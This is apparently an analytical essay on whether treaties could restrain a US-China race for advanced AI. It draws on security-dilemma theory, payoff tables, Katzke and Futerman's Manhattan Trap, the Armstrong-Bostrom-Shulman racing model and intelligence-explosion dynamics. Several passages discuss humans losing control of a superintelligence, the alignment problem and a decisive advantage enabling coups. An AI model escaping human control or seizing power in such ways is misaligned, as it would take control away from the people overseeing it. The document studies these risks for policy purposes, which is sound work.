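# Can International Agreements Restrain an AI Arms Race When the Balance of Power Fails?

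## The question and the argument behind it

An AI arms race is a contest in which states hurry to build more capable artificial intelligence because each fears what a rival might do with it first. The question is whether an international agreement could restrain such a contest. Rival states have often restrained one another without a treaty, because weaker states armed themselves or formed alliances when one state grew too strong. AI improves quickly and is hard to measure from outside, so states may respond to a rival's progress too late. They would then need another way to stop the race, and a written agreement is the obvious candidate, although no higher authority can make them keep it.

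Students of international relations call this last condition anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states that can enforce promises between them. The word does not imply chaos. A company can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, but a state whose rival breaks a treaty can do little more than protest, retaliate or withdraw. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Both are great powers, meaning states strong enough to put up a serious fight against any other state, and no outside body could force either to comply.

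An arms race is a build-up of military power in which each side's additions prompt the other's. It resembles commercial competition, and Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races in AI, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A company that falls behind loses customers and may go bankrupt, but courts and regulators still limit what the winner may do to it, whereas a defeated state may lose control of its own affairs and has no court to turn to. The two races overlap because the same private laboratories compete in both, and the rivalry between states shapes the rules for companies. In May 2026, Ferguson recounts, President Trump put off an order on voluntary reviews of new AI models, telling reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that.

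### Compute, AGI and superintelligence

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. A training run is the long computation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers against huge amounts of data until the model performs well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and training xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10²⁶, though it has low confidence in the Grok 4 figure. Runs of that size need data centres full of specialised chips, which is why many proposals for restraint start with hardware. But the compute needed to reach a given level of capability can change. By Epoch's estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, yet scored 146 to GPT-4's 126 on the institute's Capabilities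 Index, which combines many tests into a single score.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the term for AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) reports that its contributors chose their own definitions, most of which included human-level performance, a general scope and some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. "Advanced AI" covers the most capable general systems of the day and their expected successors, up to superintelligence.

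These terms matter to defence ministries because of a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and each round comes faster than the one before. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close. Sceptics, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, answer that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. The value of a small lead depends heavily on who is right.

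### Who is competing, and how far apart they are

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. For Chinese developers, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also belongs in this group. Developers in other countries are far behind. Ferguson notes that the best model from France's Mistral, in his view Europe's only real AI company, ranked 114th on one leaderboard in mid-2026.

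The most direct estimate of the gap between the two countries comes from Epoch AI, with data to December 2025. Every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate of a different gap, finding that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. (A developer of an open-weight model publishes its internal numbers so that anyone can run it, while a closed model stays on its owner's servers.) An earlier edition of that estimate gave three months. The gap between open and closed models is only a proxy for the gap between the United States and China. Most leading open models are Chinese and most leading closed ones are American, but Alibaba keeps Qwen 3.6 Plus closed, and OpenAI has released gpt-oss-120b openly.

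Most other measurements point to a somewhat longer lag. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It also said the gap was widening, but The Decoder, a technology news site, disputed this because independent measures showed a roughly constant gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber skills as of October 2026.

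By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by just 2.7 per cent in March, Business Today (2026) reported. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. These figures conflict with the others less than they seem to, because a percentage depends on the scale used, and a few per cent can represent a lot of time. On Epoch's index, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 158, about 5 per cent more than GPT-5's 150, and was released more than eight months later.

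Impressions of the gap between American and Chinese AI change faster than measurements of it. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one set of coding tests, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By the autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on another index, that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and that the lag could reach nine months. That index had changed its method in the meantime, which accounts for some of China's drop. A lag of six to nine months seems the fairest estimate for late 2026. It may be longer, since all these estimates date a model by its public release and American laboratories often hold their best models back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens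 to Chinese AI?* adds two months for this, as a personal guess.

The gap also reflects Chinese developers' reliance on American models. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of some 13 months. Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If that is right, a slowdown by the American laboratories would also slow the Chinese ones, at least in part, and the Americans could safely show more restraint than the gap in months suggests. However, the estimate rests on little evidence.

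### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race for superintelligence. One is that the United States could be overtaken, since at most one party can win and an American victory isn't guaranteed. They also doubt that China is racing yet, and a highly public American effort to win might persuade it to start.

Another danger is war. States can count planes and missiles, but estimates of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two rivals may both believe they would win a fight. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a state that is falling behind might hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A state also has a motive to strike early if it expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose terms on everyone, including nuclear powers.

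Loss of human control is a danger that earlier arms races did not pose. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a very capable system pursues the goals its makers intend, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Building such a system carelessly is quicker than building it safely, so a race favours developers who neglect safety. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that by hypothesis we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses, too, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. This answers the objection but does not establish how likely the danger is, and they say that none of their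 scenarios is inevitable.

Fear of being overtaken is a reason to speed up AI development, while the dangers of war and loss of control are reasons to slow down. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024 that the United States address both by racing to a comfortable lead, then giving up some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the lead was secure, and that the United States might never choose to give any of it up. An agreement is another option, because neither side gets overtaken by slowing down if each can see that the other has slowed too.

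### Three kinds of agreement

A bilateral agreement binds two states, here the United States and China. It is the easiest to negotiate, but it leaves gaps, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and Chinese companies have rented computing power in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A multilateral agreement that binds many states on equal terms can close such gaps, but bargaining is slow and many states may hold out. A third form, between these two, is a multilateral agreement built around two leading powers, which settle the core terms with each other and then bring in chip-making states, hosts of data centres and other AI developers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came about in much this way, from drafts that Washington and Moscow had first agreed on. Because frontier AI development is so concentrated, this third form looks like the most natural fit.

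### The argument in seven premises

The case for an international agreement to restrain an AI arms race rests on seven claims. The first four are about whether one is needed, and the last three are about whether it could work. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were all independent, the chance that all seven were true would be about 21 per cent. That is a reason to examine each claim separately, though the figure is not a forecast, because the claims are not independent and some kind of agreement might be worth having even if one or two were false.

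1. Fear, more than greed, drives the race. If so, proof that the rival has stopped takes away the main reason to continue. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would let America slow down, and getting no clear answer; she blames anxiety about China more than any benchmark. If profit or a wish to dominate were the real motive, reassurance would change little, and restraint would have to come from making the race costly, for example through regulation at home.

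2. Balancing would normally limit the danger. Balancing means countering a stronger or threatening state by building up one's own power or by allying with others. Suppose instead that it has often failed. AI would then be breaking nothing that worked, and the case for an agreement would have to rest on the general record of rivalry between states, with or without AI.

3. Advanced AI can defeat balancing, because one state's lead might become decisive before the others notice or can respond. Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, denies that AGI would permit a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys and other countermeasures against an attack that nobody can rehearse. If he is right, a state that falls behind is still safe from conquest, and an agreement becomes mainly a guard against accidents and misuse. Karl Mueller adds in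 the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of such a strike could still bring on an attack.

4. Deterrence by threat does not fill the gap. States might warn each other that they will sabotage or bomb any project that comes close to a decisive advantage. Were such threats dependable, they would produce restraint with no treaty at all, and a text would only record limits that the threats already imposed.

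5. An agreement can be made to hold without an enforcer. This requires that each party does better over time by complying than by cheating, and that the others can react before a cheat has won. If it cannot be done, only a world authority or a single dominant state could stop the race, and the second of these is what the racers are afraid of in the first place.

6. Its terms can be verified. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in that collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control: civilian and military systems are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a state's economic and military secrets. Should verification prove impossible, an agreement would bind honest parties and leave cheats free. What remained would be modest, such as joint research on safety, which each side has reason to pursue whatever the other does.

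7. The main powers want it. Washington and Beijing both voice concern about AI, and it is far from clear that either would accept limits on itself. If they do not want an agreement, the best-designed one stays on paper. Of all seven claims, though, this is the one that a single serious accident could change within weeks, and inspectors and technical standards take much longer than that to prepare.

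## The security dilemma and whether AI creates one

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups living side by side in anarchy, where each gathers power because it fears that another will attack or dominate it. This makes its neighbours less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the build-up has no natural end, and it can happen even if none of them wants to conquer another.

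States with good intentions can still threaten each other, because many of the things that protect a state can also hurt its neighbours. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone but burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary complained that it could expose Britain to conquest, while no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the German fleet was an anti-British weapon, but German trade and colonies had long been vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

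AI creates a security dilemma when a capability that protects one state also threatens another. A system that can find flaws in its owner's computer networks can probably find them in a rival's too. But an arms race can also have other causes, and reassuring rivals would do little to address some of them.

### Four games that look alike

Jervis starts from the stag hunt, which he takes from Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he eats a little and the rest go hungry. Every hunter likes stag best, so the only reason to leave is the suspicion that someone else will. This game is also called a trust dilemma.

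Many writers equate the security dilemma with the prisoner's dilemma, which differs from the stag hunt only in that each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates. In a single round, cheating is then the better choice whatever the other player does, so trust makes no difference. Repeated rounds can change this if each side can detect and punish cheating. In the game called deadlock, a state prefers an open race even to mutual restraint, usually because it wants to dominate and expects to win. Such a state faces no dilemma and gains nothing from a treaty.

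An example with invented numbers shows how much these rankings matter. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at 2 and restraining alone at 0. Let p be the chance it gives that the rival will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is worth more if p is above two thirds. If the government instead values racing alone at 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever p is. The government then always races, even though it still prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race.

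Fear of losing control of AI lowers the value of mutual racing, because two hurried projects may end with nobody in charge of the result. If that value falls to −4 and racing alone is still worth 5, racing is worth 9p − 4, where p is the probability that the rival restrains itself. The government then races only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will restrain itself.

| Game | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | When a state restrains itself |
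|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | If it puts the chance of the rival's restraint at two thirds or more |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Never, in a single round |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | −4 | 0 | Unless it is more than 80% sure of the rival's restraint |
| Deadlock | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Never |

The numbers are only illustrative, but in any game of chicken, a state that trusts its rival to hold back has a reason to race. Each side therefore wants to look as if it will never back down. Jervis lists tactics for this, including tying one's own hands and pretending not to understand the situation. So a government that loudly dismisses the risk of losing control of AI may believe what it says, or it may be trying to make its rival back down.

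Chicken also assumes that catastrophe requires both states to race, but one careless project might be enough. Suppose that racing alone is worth only 1 and restraining alone is worth −2, because the disaster would also reach the cautious state. Restraint is then the better choice at every level of trust. But this holds only for a government that considers a joint race worse than a rival's victory. A government that values restraining alone at −5, below the −4 for mutual racing, is back in a trust dilemma and restrains only if p is at least one quarter. Two governments could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree on whether to restrain, because only one of them considers defeat worse.

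Governments sometimes write such rankings down. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a railway, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build, and it never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Arguments for an AI race that compare only an American victory with a Chinese one also leave out the possibility that neither country races.

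### Reassure or deter?

Outsiders cannot observe how a rival ranks these outcomes, and a frightened state and a greedy one may behave alike for years. Two models of conflict make opposite assumptions about which kind of state the rival is. In the spiral model, states that want only security drive each other into competition and sometimes into war. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) describes the security dilemma as this model's rational foundation. In the deterrence model, the rival is greedy and stops only when strength and firmness make aggression unprofitable.

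Frightened and greedy rivals call for opposite policies. A concession calms a frightened rival by reducing the danger that led it to arm, but a greedy rival takes it as weakness and asks for more. A build-up deters a greedy state but gives a frightened one more reason to fear. Britain in the 1930s believed that Hitler had limited grievances and tried to meet them. Jervis observes that this policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but that it helped to destroy Europe. In the 1920s, France may have made the opposite mistake, adding to the hostility it feared by keeping a large army and reacting quickly to German assertiveness.

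States are especially bad at telling the two cases apart when they think their own innocence is obvious. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that the new NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He suggested that any country that felt threatened by it had a guilty conscience. By that reasoning, any Soviet protest was evidence against the Soviet Union. American opinion later shifted, and by the 1970s, according to a survey that Jervis cites, 36 per cent of American military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive.

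The AI debate shows the same dilemma. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", presumably as protection against dictatorships. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that such statements give Chinese and Russian leaders clear reason to worry about their own security. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, which is no more reassuring. An outsider would struggle to tell from these statements whether the speaker wanted safety or dominance, and Washington has the same difficulty with Chinese statements.

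When motives are this unclear, the most useful measures are those that help in both cases. Jervis emphasizes the harm a state suffers if it cooperates and the other side doesn't. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does. Whether the United States could do so was the central disagreement in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters held that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. A decade later some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles in hardened sites, because a less vulnerable rival has less reason to panic. By the same logic, nuclear forces and computer networks that could withstand a more advanced AI would make restraint less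 risky for whoever fell behind.

### Four worlds, and where AI belongs

Technology affects that cost through what Jervis calls the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis asks whether a dollar spent on defence can offset a dollar spent on attack, which mostly affects arms races, and whether it is better to strike first or wait with existing forces, which matters most in a crisis. His second variable is whether others can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If they can, a state that wants only security can buy weapons that do not alarm others. Together the two variables give four possible worlds.

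| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The most dangerous world. States that want only security act like aggressors, and arms races are likely. | A security dilemma exists, but a state can become safer without greatly endangering others. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms differ** | Little security dilemma, because peaceful states can show what they are. Aggression may still pay. | The safest world. States can spend less on arms and have little to fear. |

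Today's AI is dual-use (the same model can serve a hospital and an army), so it clearly belongs in the upper row. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could strengthen cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for breaking it, which could affect the systems that command nuclear weapons. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the chips inside are training a coding assistant or a system for breaking into military networks.

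It is harder to judge whether AI favours attack or defence. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to think it favours attack: it might help to invent biological weapons, find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The counterarguments are Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike and the possibility that spies could quickly copy any advance. Jervis adds that when neither side can protect its cities from nuclear retaliation, each can be patient, much as if defence had the advantage.

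On this evidence, present-day AI fits best in the upper right-hand world. It troubles rivals because they cannot tell what it is for, but it does not yet threaten a nuclear power's survival. Cyber operations may be an exception, since a state that finds a secret flaw in an enemy's network has a reason to exploit it before the enemy repairs it. Superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive advantage would move all states to the upper left-hand world.

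Two arguments would place AI in the lower row. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres. That would put it at the lower left. Others propose steering AI development towards tools that favour defenders. If that worked, it would create the safest of the four worlds, but Rendall and colleagues say that whether and how it can be done needs more research.

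Leaders' beliefs about the balance between attack and defense may matter more than the balance itself. Before 1914 most European governments expected a short war that the attacker would win, because Bismarck's wars had gone that way. They armed heavily and signed up allies in advance, and when the crisis came their armies rushed to move first. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage, and the war was long and enormously destructive. At sea, everyone knew what submarines, mines and coastal forts could do to an attacking fleet, so the navies prepared to defend themselves and were in no hurry to move first. Mueller's warning about a mistaken fear of a disarming strike fits this history, and convincing evidence that AI can't make such a strike possible would be very valuable.

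### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman make the most direct case that an AI race is a trust dilemma. They accept the premises of those who want the United States to race and argue that these premises count against racing.

The argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive advantage. This requires a sudden leap in military power, because rivals would have time to match or disrupt a gradual increase. It also requires a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. The argument also assumes that states are well informed and rational, and care above all about survival, an outlook that international relations scholars call defensive realism. A state that didn't know what superintelligence could do, or didn't mind a rival having it, would have no reason to race.

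The first of three dangers the paper identifies is an early strike by a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent. A racing state could avoid such a strike if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to keep the project secret, though energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Its rivals might also stay calm because they thought they could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying is also a problem for the racing state, because a rival that succeeds at it keeps pace and one that fails has more reason to attack.

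The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that it becomes both worse and more probable if AI gives a decisive advantage. Losing control of a system able to overwhelm the armed forces of great powers would be terrible, and the rapid improvement needed to get so far ahead would leave little time to develop methods of control. The remaining danger is that the company, project leader or security agency in charge of such a system would have the same decisive advantage over its own country. This would make a coup much easier, and might end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to save.

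From this, Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint even to winning alone, and would race only if it expected the other to. If they are right, states need only enough evidence of each other's restraint. They think verification could be "far from perfect" and still provide it.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that states want only to survive. Such a state gains little from winning a race that nobody else has entered. But if it also values dominance, or the wealth that superintelligence might bring, winning alone may be worth more to it than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Even a purely defensive state could end up in one because, as Jervis stresses, leaders cannot bind their successors. A government that trusts its rival today may still want superintelligence as insurance against whoever rules there in ten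 years.

Their numbers don't show how much trust is needed either. Their payoff table, read in the usual way with the row player's payoff first, makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does, so there is no dilemma. They presumably list the column player's payoff first. On that reading, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0, and a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will.

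Elsewhere, however, they imagine an American government that is 90 per cent confident of controlling a superintelligence it builds, and that sees a 20 per cent chance of China's building one if America doesn't. It regards a Chinese superintelligence and a loss of control as equally bad. It races because racing carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and restraint a 20 per cent risk. To hold back, this government would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build a superintelligence. Racing also carries dangers of war and of a coup, and counting them would lower the confidence required. If they raised the total risk of racing to 40 per cent, for example, anything above 60 per cent would be enough.

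A threshold that can lie anywhere between 11 and 90 per cent is little help in deciding how good inspections must be. Katzke and Futerman do establish the narrower but still useful point that anyone who argues for racing because superintelligence would be decisive has to count the dangers of a decisive weapon. Their argument does not apply to those who want to lead in AI for commercial reasons. Their optimism about inspection also depends on superintelligence continuing to need enormous data centres, and they concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this. They pass over the problem that the largest training runs today are commercial, so an inspector would have to judge when an ordinary product had become something else.

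### How rivalry wears down caution

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman ask the related question of how much safety racers would give up to win. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it comes first. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team scores 1 for its own safe success and 0 for a disaster. Its score for a rival's safe success depends on the enmity between teams. With no enmity it scores 1, and with full enmity it scores 0, the same as for a disaster.

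In this model, more enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and adding teams can too. The danger is greatest when winning depends more on cutting corners than on skill. If two teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would be tempted to overtake it by being more reckless. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60 per cent.

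Surprisingly, the danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. For example, suppose two teams have full enmity and each team's capability could be anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose full safety because cutting corners would be likely to do them more harm than good. If both capabilities are public, the teams can see when a race is close, and the average risk is about 42 per cent.

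This is less of a problem for agreements, which usually depend on openness, than it looks, because the teams in the model cannot agree to stop and the information they receive is about who is ahead. In a trust dilemma, the useful information is whether the rival is racing at all. An inspector could provide it without the harm seen in the model by confirming that no forbidden training run was under way, without revealing how good each side's models were. Public rankings of American and Chinese models mostly show who is ahead, not whether either side is racing.

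### Is there a race at all?

Some scholars doubt that the United States and China are in a race to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story that China is locked in such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues are doubtful themselves because they see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and because China's public words and actions do not suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Washington hasn't been consistent either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

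*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and officials use the idea of an AI race to argue against safety rules. In March 2025, OpenAI told the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that America would lose to China without it, but the ban never became law. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in rivalry exaggerated foreign threats.

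The companies that profit from talk of a race may still be right that there is one, and they know more than most about how fast the technology is moving. China's public restraint is also weak evidence against a race, because a country short of advanced chips might look much the same whether it was racing as hard as it could or not racing at all. Nobody has shown that China is in an all-out race for superintelligence, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion than that. The two countries are clearly competing commercially in AI.

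Even a false belief in a race can start a real one. In the stag hunt, a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to doubt him, and soon it makes sense for everyone to chase rabbits. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could draw China into one in the same way. If the race is driven by fear that rests on thin evidence, that fear should be easier to relieve than fear of a proven threat, and even modest inspections might be enough. But some of the people who spread it benefit from lighter regulation, and a good inspection report from China would not change that.

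## How the balance of power works and what AI does to it

The balance of power is a process by which states keep any one of them from growing strong enough to dominate the rest. The phrase can also mean that rivals have roughly equal power, but the process doesn't depend on equality. Suppose three states have armies of strength 5, 3 and 3. The strongest could beat either of the others separately, but the two weaker states have 6 together and can hold it off. If instead two states start at 5 each and one grows to 10 while the other does nothing, no balancing has taken place, even though they started equal.

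A balance of power does not guarantee peace, because states have often gone to war to stop a rival from dominating them. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the classic modern account of balancing, called an international system stable if it stayed anarchic and kept roughly the same number of great powers. A system can be stable in this sense through centuries of war. In everyday speech, stability means the absence of war, which a single dominant state might provide. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that America's lead after the Cold War made war between great powers less likely, because no other state could hope to challenge it.

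With AI, preserving the balance of power can conflict with keeping the peace. Bombing a rival's data centres might preserve the balance, but it would start a war. If a state instead submitted to the first owner of a superintelligence, it would keep the peace but lose its independence.

### How states balance, and why they sometimes don't

Waltz thought balancing needs only anarchy and states that want to survive. A balance can form without any state wanting one, just as a market price can form without any shopkeeper intending it. A threatened state can balance internally, by building up its own economy and forces, or externally, by finding allies or splitting its opponent's alliance. Waltz also expected states to copy whatever worked for the leading power, which is often the cheapest way to balance internally.

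When there are only two great powers, no third state is strong enough to change the balance between them, so each relies mainly on its own efforts. Waltz considered this more dependable than relying on allies, because a state knows its own strength better than an ally's intentions. AI today is similar, with the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. Whether balancing works between them therefore depends mostly on how fast the one behind can build or copy what the leader has.

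States also have alternatives to balancing. Bandwagoning means joining the stronger side in the hope of being spared or sharing its gains. Buck-passing means leaving the work of stopping that side to another state. A middle-sized country that assumes Washington and Beijing will keep each other in check is buck-passing. One that ties its armed forces to the best foreign AI models may be bandwagoning, or it may only want good software.

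Waltz's critics doubt that states balance as readily as he thought. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states respond to threats more than to power alone, so they also consider how close a strong state is, how well it can attack and what it seems to want. Randall Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2006) explains that states often respond too little or too late because their leaders disagree about the danger or can't raise the money and support to meet it. Both problems could be severe with AI. A leading state that looked friendly might get too far ahead to catch before anyone tried to stop it, and a government whose ministers disagreed about whether superintelligence was possible would probably lose months arguing.

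### What balancing needs

To balance in time, a state has to notice that a rival is gaining, and then it has to do something about it before the gain becomes decisive. If it can't do enough alone, it needs partners whose strength adds to its own. All of this gets harder if the leader's advantage makes its next advantage easier to win. And if everything else fails, the weaker state can still deter conquest if it can hit back after an attack. Balancing is therefore most reliable under five conditions:

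1. Rivals can see power shifting.
2. They have time to respond.
3. Partners can add their power together.
4. A lead does not feed on itself.
5. The weaker side keeps a survivable means of retaliation.

AI makes it harder to see power shifting. METR, a group that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October as a year earlier, and that extra computing power was not the reason. Its evidence included test scores for three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen. If METR is right, a foreign analyst who counted Anthropic's chips would have missed the change.

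The rest of the world learned about the speed-up because METR published a report, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning about its cause. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the company said it was concerned that the details might help other companies achieve the same speed-up. This commercial secrecy also hides information from foreign governments, whether or not anyone intends it to.

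Whether rivals have time to respond depends on the kind of response. A trailing country may need years to build chip factories, but it can copy a published method in weeks or months. So far the gap between American and Chinese models has been short and steady enough for China to keep responding. The danger is that progress could accelerate until the same lag in months meant a much larger gap in capability.

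Partners can't combine AI as easily as they can combine armies. Two countries whose best models are both at level 3 do not together have a model at level 6. They could pool chips, data and researchers to train a better one, but that would take time and require sharing closely held secrets. Russia, China's most powerful partner, would also add little to China's AI. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, describes Russia as badly behind at every level from semiconductors to advanced models, which leaves it with nuclear weapons and natural resources to offer.

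The United States has more useful partners than China does, because Taiwan makes advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them. These partners can weaken a rival by refusing to sell to it, even if they never build a leading model. External balancing would therefore work better against a Chinese lead than against an American one.

### When a lead feeds on itself

Wealthy states have always been able to invest their wealth to gain more, but AI may also do the research that improves AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an early lead could speed up progress in AI and other technologies, quickly changing the balance of power.

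Suppose the leader starts at a capability level of 1 and a rival follows exactly the same path, always four months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the rival always has half the leader's capability. Now suppose AI speeds up the research, so that the leader's successive doublings take 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months.

| Month | Leader's level | Rival's level | Leader's advantage | Advantage with steady doubling |
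|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 6 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 7 | 8 | 1.7 | 4.8 times | 2 times |
| 7.5 | 16 | 1.8 | 8.7 times | 2 times |

The rival is four months behind in every row, but the leader's advantage rises from 2 times to about 5 times by month 7 and about 9 times by month 7.5. Slow intelligence gathering makes this worse. If the rival's information is two months old, in month 7.5 it sees the leader's level from month 5.5, which was about 3.4. It compares this with its own 1.8 and concludes that the leader is less than twice as good.

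*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a model with the same halving pattern, published in 1985 by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AIs do the research that makes computers faster. Because they run on those computers themselves, each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the model's computing speed becomes infinite after four years. In the illustration above, this would happen in month 8.

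Ord thinks this is very unlikely, because every round of improvement takes some minimum time. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but developing better ways to train a model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines may take decades. Once the rounds stop getting shorter, he expects growth to settle at a fast but steady rate, and later to level off as it approaches some limit.

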